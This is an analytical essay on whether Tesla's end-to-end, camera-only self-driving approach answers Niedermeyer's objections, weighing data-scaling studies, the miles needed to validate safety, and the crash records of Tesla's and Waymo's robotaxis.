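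Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British company Wayve, has long argued that end-to-end learning also makes it easier to expand. Developers who depend on detailed maps and hand-written rules must redo much of that work in each new city, while a learned system can reuse its training. But Wayve, unlike Tesla, isn't committed to cameras alone. The system it has developed with Nissan also uses radar and lidar. So one can accept the case for end-to-end learning and still agree with Niedermeyer about sensors.

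Waymo accepts part of this case too. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes replacing many specialised networks with a few large ones because the older arrangement had become impossible to maintain. The company expects its networks to improve with more data and computing power, much as language models have. But it rejects a single network that goes from pixels to steering commands, because engineers can't easily tell how such a system makes its decisions.

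Waymo therefore added a separate safety system that checks every path the main software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block any path that risks a collision. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they "are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale.

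This is the most relevant evidence against Tesla's design, since it comes from a company that runs cars without drivers and has tried both approaches. But Waymo's post gives no test results for the end-to-end system and no figure for the safety bar. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the answer. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour Waymo, which has a head start, and that faster progress in AI could still prove the company wrong. Waymo's experience also doesn't show what a network trained on Tesla's much larger collection of clips could do.

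The separate check also has limits. Waymo describes it as AI-based, and it presumably uses much the same sensor data as the main software. If neither system detects an obstacle, the check won't help. It is more useful when the main software detects an obstacle but still chooses a dangerous path. A network trained to imitate drivers could make this kind of error without anyone knowing why.

### How the new design affects Niedermeyer's objections

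Of Niedermeyer's complaints, end-to-end learning most weakens the one that customers don't annotate what they encounter. In version 12, the driver's steering and braking serve as the annotation for every clip Tesla uses. Tesla still has to find the useful clips, but so does Waymo, which now uses automatic labelling and an AI "critic" to search millions of miles of driving a week for poor behaviour. Trained testers can still explain why they took over, but neither company could rely on people to write notes about that much driving.

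Niedermeyer's warning about hidden errors has become stronger. He was writing about the networks of 2019, so applying his "black box" objection to version 12 is my inference. When a car running the older software hit something, engineers could check the software's description of the scene. If the obstacle was missing, the perception stage had failed, and if it was there, they could look for the fault in the planning code. A single network doesn't have to separate perception from planning, so engineers may not be able to trace a fault this way.

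Tesla has made its newest software a little easier to inspect. Version 15, which it began sending to North American customers on 21 November 2026, has a display, generated by the driving model, that shows the car's surroundings and planned actions, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026). The display might reveal that the car has missed a truck, but not that it recognises trucks by their hazard lights, because the picture would look correct until a truck appeared with its lights off.

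More computing power makes such an error easier to fix once Tesla has found it. Niedermeyer feared that Tesla would have to throw away progress and retrain, but with Cortex, retraining is much less of a setback than it would have been in 2019. Validating the retrained network is still slow. The old design made validation easier, because an engineer who edited the stop-sign code could be fairly sure that the car would still handle roundabouts as before.

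Tesla's turn to reinforcement learning also supports what Niedermeyer said about simulation, because this kind of training is normally done in a simulator. The better a company's simulator is, the less its fleet size matters. Tesla can still use its clips to make simulated drivers behave more realistically, but that is a smaller advantage than Musk claimed in 2019.

More computing power and end-to-end learning barely address Niedermeyer's objection about sensors. An end-to-end network may pick up a faint outline that an older perception stage would have discarded, and Tesla says version 14.3 sees better in poor visibility. But Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo's models had far better visibility with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them removed. Waymo sells that combination, so it isn't neutral, but the physical argument about glare doesn't depend on Waymo's claim.

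The new design doesn't answer his objection about validation either. According to 凤凰网, Tesla says that version 15 handles key safety situations 25 times as well as the previous version. If that meant 25 times as many miles between serious errors, a car that used to make one every 10,000 miles, for example, would now make one every 250,000. It would still make serious errors more often than Tesla estimates the average American driver has a major collision. Whether the car was safe enough to drive unsupervised would depend on how many of those errors led to crashes and on the older version's actual error rate.

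## Whether more data makes a car safe without a driver

Tesla uses driving data to train its software and cites the miles its customers drive as evidence that the software is safe. To show that a car is safe without a driver, Tesla needs to know how often the car crashes when nobody is there to correct the software.

### How driving models improve with data

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia measured how extra data affects a small, simple end-to-end network. The researchers trained the network on ten sets of driving video, each twice as long as the one before, from 16 hours to 8,192. The network received an image from the front camera, the car's current motion and the next manoeuvre on its route, and predicted the path the human driver would take over the next three seconds. The researchers tested it in regions that its training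 data didn't cover.

With 4,096 hours of training data, the predicted position after three seconds was off by 0.936 metres on average. Doubling the data cut this to 0.912 metres, an improvement of less than 3 percent. The researchers fitted a curve to all ten results:

*E* = 0.543 + 1.358 × *x*^(−0.396)

Here *x* is the number of hours and *E* is the error as a fraction of what it was with 16 hours of data. More data can reduce only the second term. Cutting that term tenfold takes 10^(1/0.396), or about 335, times as many hours. Starting from 8,192 hours, that means about 2.7 million hours, or 83 million miles at the same average speed. Tesla's customers now drive that far on FSD in about two days. Another tenfold cut would require 335 times as many miles, about 28 billion, which would take them roughly two years.

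The first term is a floor that stays the same however much data the network gets. With 8,192 hours of data, the fitted error is 0.581, and the floor accounts for 93 percent of it. Unlimited data would therefore reduce the total error by less than 7 percent on this curve, which makes a tenfold cut impossible. Naumann and colleagues estimated that even a 5 percent improvement would take another 273,000 hours of driving.

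The floor depends partly on that network. A larger version reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192. Some of the error probably also comes from differences between drivers, because two competent people may brake at slightly different moments on the same road.

Extra data stopped helping far sooner when the researchers let the network drive in a simulator. On two highway routes with little traffic, the average distance the car drove before leaving the drivable area levelled off at about 1 km with 256 hours of training data. Naumann and colleagues attributed this partly to the way small mistakes build up in imitation learning. They suggested adding examples of recovery and training the network in simulation, both of which Tesla can do. The plateau therefore suggests that imitation alone may not be enough, but it is a poor basis for predicting how FSD will improve.

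Waymo got a more encouraging result. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks on up to 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The networks received a description of the scene instead of camera images, and predicted how road users would move over the next 11 seconds. As the researchers increased the computing power for training, failures in simulated driving kept falling, though towards a floor here too. With ten times as much computing power, it was best to make the network about four times as large and use a little under three times as much data.

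Neither study measured how often a car would crash on the road. Waymo counted a simulated drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or got much farther or less far along its route than the human driver had. Baniodeh and colleagues cautioned that establishing a power law would require a study covering a far wider range of computing power. The rate of improvement also depends on the training method. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) found that driving networks gain more from extra data if they are also trained to predict what the cameras will see next.

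Average error is an especially poor guide to how a network handles rare events. A situation that comes up once in 10 million miles has almost no effect on the average, so a network could steadily lower its average error and still hit a mattress that slid off a truck. Karpathy's triggers address this by choosing which clips to add. A 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues supports this approach. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the study found that adding rare scenarios helped a driving model more than adding random ones.

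Karpathy, who left Tesla in 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he thought Tesla's strategy was more scalable than Waymo's, but that self-driving still needed a great deal of work. He called this work a "march of nines", in which going from 90 percent reliability to 99 percent takes about as much effort as going from 99 to 99.9. Each nine cuts failures tenfold. If Tesla relied on data alone and its failures followed Nvidia's curve without the floor, each nine would take 335 times as much data as the last. It is plausible that the effort per nine stays constant, as Karpathy says, only because engineers also improve the network, the choice of clips and the training method.

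### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

The formula for the chance that a fleet never meets a rare situation also applies to crashes. If a car averages *r* fatal crashes per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. So if a car has driven *n* miles without a fatal crash, its rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence.

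America had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. To show that it is no worse than that, a car would have to drive 250 million miles (3/0.000000012) without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles. The calculation assumes that the software stays the same, but Tesla and Waymo update theirs regularly.

This supports Niedermeyer's view that validation is the hard part, and suggests that the "millions of miles" he mentioned in 2019 were too few to measure fatal crashes. Companies can use less severe crashes as a guide, because these happen more often and so take fewer miles to measure. But the ratio of minor to fatal crashes may differ between software and human drivers, so a car that almost never has low-speed collisions could still fail to detect a trailer across a highway.

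Supervised miles measure the software and the driver together, so they don't show how safe the software would be alone. If they did, Tesla would have ample evidence, since its customers drive 250 million miles on FSD in about a week. If the software alone would cause a major collision every *M* miles and the driver prevents a fraction *c* of them, the car has one every *M*/(1 − *c*) miles. Tesla claimed in November 2025 that its North American customers drove about 5 million miles on FSD per major collision (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). If drivers prevented 90 percent of the collisions, the software alone would have one every 500,000 miles, which is close to Tesla's estimate for the average American driver on non-highway roads. If they prevented 99 percent, it would have one every 50,000 miles.

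Takeovers give some idea of how much the drivers contribute. Fortune (2025) reported in July that volunteers who log FSD's problems were recording a critical takeover about every 340 miles. Most of these takeovers probably didn't prevent a crash, but if one in 100 prevented a major collision, the software alone would have had one about every 34,000 miles. For the software to match the average American driver off the highway, no more than about one takeover in 1,500 could have prevented a major collision. The volunteers may not be typical, and Tesla has released several versions since, so these figures are weak evidence about the current software.

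### Tesla's November 2025 safety claims

Tesla said in the same report that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the national average. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, replied in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that "we can conclude nothing useful" about FSD's safety from it. He pointed out that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that every new car has. A better comparison is with newer Teslas driven manually, with features such as automatic braking switched on. On highways, Tesla reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and 5 million for those cars, so FSD's advantage shrinks from about sixfold to 1.8-fold.

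Even that might not be due to FSD. Koopman noted that people tend to use it on easier stretches of road, and that it reportedly switches off in sun glare, so the human does the hardest driving. Tesla counted a crash against FSD only if the software had been on in the five seconds before it, while the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, uses 30 seconds. The worst crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them. Koopman thought a fair comparison might show that FSD made driving either safer or more dangerous.

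Koopman also objected that Tesla mostly counts crashes that set off an airbag, while the national figure includes any crash in which a car was towed. Tesla acknowledges that the assumptions behind its national average could make it too high or too low. It split the national rate between highways and other roads in the same proportions as crashes among its own manually driven cars, so the estimate of 505,000 miles per major collision depends partly on how Tesla owners drive. Tesla considers the comparison within its own fleet the most direct one, and Koopman agrees that this is the right comparison to make, but it would have to match roads, conditions and drivers.

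Crashes have risen as customers use FSD more. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) says NHTSA received reports of 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. Customers drove roughly a billion miles on FSD that month, so even if all four fatal crashes happened on FSD, its fatal crash rate would be well below the national rate. This is mildly good evidence for FSD with a driver supervising, but it has the same weaknesses as Tesla's own comparison and can't show what would have happened without the driver.

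### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla's robotaxis provide more relevant evidence. At first each car had a safety monitor who could intervene, so those miles also reflected the performance of the software and a human together. On 22 January 2026 Tesla began running some cars without a monitor. Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that these cars had driven more than 380,000 miles by July with "zero notable incidents". Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that they passed 1 million miles in early September. By 18 October they had driven about 3.1 million.

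Tesla now carries passengers on public roads in cars with no human inside to take over. This counts against Niedermeyer, who had doubted that Tesla could get from supervised software to validated driverless cars with cameras alone. Tesla did it about six years later than Musk predicted and only in limited areas, but millions of driverless miles are hard to reconcile with the view that its approach is impossible.

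It is less clear how safe those miles were. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, in the newsletter Motorhead (2026), counted 24 driverless crashes in NHTSA's data up to the end of September, over nearly 2 million miles, or about one every 83,000 miles. With so few crashes, chance could easily have changed the total, and the 95 percent range runs from about one every 56,000 miles to one every 130,000.

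Motorhead argues that the robotaxis are getting less safe, because their crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But mileage rose faster. The robotaxis had nine crashes in perhaps 450,000 miles up to the end of July, or one every 50,000 miles. They had the next 15 in about 1.5 million miles, or one every 100,000. That looks like an improvement, but 24 crashes are too few to rule out chance.

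The same caution applies to comparing cars with and without monitors. In February 2026, EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) reported 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, nearly all with a monitor on board. The comparison doesn't show that removing the monitors made the cars safer, because the software had changed by the summer and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

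EVXL compared its figure with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, which would make the crash rate of Tesla's cars about nine times as high. But people don't report most minor crashes to the police. Tesla cites government estimates that 60 percent of crashes with only property damage and 32 percent of crashes with injuries go unreported. About 72 percent of reported crashes involve only property damage, so there are about 220 crashes for every 100 reported, or one every 226,000 miles. TechSpot uses a similar figure of 200,000 miles.

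Tesla's robotaxis still crash more often than that, but many of their crashes are very minor. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) says the eight crashes happened in the Cybercab's first two months. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that the four during driverless service happened at about 5 miles per hour or less. A human driver who scraped a bollard at that speed might not report it. The average human also drives many miles on highways, where crashes are rarer than on city streets.

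Injuries are a fairer comparison because people are more likely to report them. Tesla published its first safety report on the driverless cars in October 2026. DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-written brief, summarises it. Tesla reported no injuries or airbag deployments over the 3.1 million miles, and estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments. If nine is the right expected number of injury crashes, the chance of none is e^(−9), or about one in 8,000.

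That would be strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but Motorhead lists a driverless crash that put someone in hospital. It may have happened during testing, since Webtekno attributes both of the Cybercab's injury crashes to high-speed tests with a driver. One injury crash where nine were expected would still be a good result. The choice of baseline matters more, because if careful drivers on the same streets would have had only three injury crashes, a car no safer than those drivers would have one or none about a fifth of the time.

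Outsiders have had trouble checking such details. EVXL reported in February that Tesla had redacted the description of every crash as confidential business information, while Waymo and other companies described theirs. Tesla had also taken five months to update one report to show that the crash had sent someone to hospital. By November, Motorhead could draw on some of Tesla's descriptions, so Tesla or NHTSA appears to have released more.

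Those descriptions show that humans still do some of the driving. In five of the crashes since the service began, three of them since January, a Tesla employee was steering the car remotely. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. A car that stops safely when it can't proceed hasn't failed dangerously, but Tesla's robotaxis sometimes need a human driver, and Tesla hasn't said how often.

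Tesla has driven too few driverless miles to show much about the risk of fatal crashes. At the national rate, 3.1 million miles would produce about 0.04 deaths, so Tesla was very likely to have none however good or bad its software was. Its highest weekly total up to mid-October was 558,000 driverless miles. At that pace, reaching 250 million would take more than eight years, though its mileage is growing quickly. Kothari notes that Tesla didn't make clear whether the 10 million autonomous miles it announced in December include supervised ones.

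### Waymo's record

*Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and was averaging 3.9 million a week, seven times Tesla's best week. Musk said the competition "was never a real contest" after Tesla's cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin in one October week, against 406,000 for Waymo. But the 406,000 was Waymo's weekly average from April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months late.

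The gap in fleet size is smaller. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and operated in 15 American metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). Tesla reported driverless miles in seven cities that month, and Kothari puts its fleet at more than 1,300 in December. That number comes from Robotaxi Tracker, which relies partly on sightings by the public, and such counts can be far off. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) reported only eight active cars in Austin in one September week, but Tesla's driverless fleet covered nearly a million miles that month.

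Waymo has driven far enough to estimate its rate of serious crashes, and in September 2026 it claimed 95 percent fewer of them than human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) gives a smaller advantage and makes an exception of Austin, where Tesla runs most of its robotaxis. Koopman considers Waymo's human benchmark much more careful than Tesla's. But David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver.

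Even Waymo has only just driven the 250 million miles needed to assess its death rate. One of its cars was involved in a fatal crash in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. Waymo wasn't to blame, but the crash still counts in a comparison with the national death rate, which also includes drivers who weren't at fault.

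Waymo's success is the best evidence for Niedermeyer's claim that a company doesn't need Tesla's fleet to build a driverless car. The 447,000 hours in Waymo's 2025 study came from 5.6 million miles of driving, which Tesla's customers now cover on FSD in about four hours. Waymo may use more data than that to train its cars' software, but it got a large driverless service running before Tesla did, with far less driving to learn from. Waymo also had better sensors, detailed maps and more than a decade of work, so its record can't show how much Tesla's data helps Tesla.
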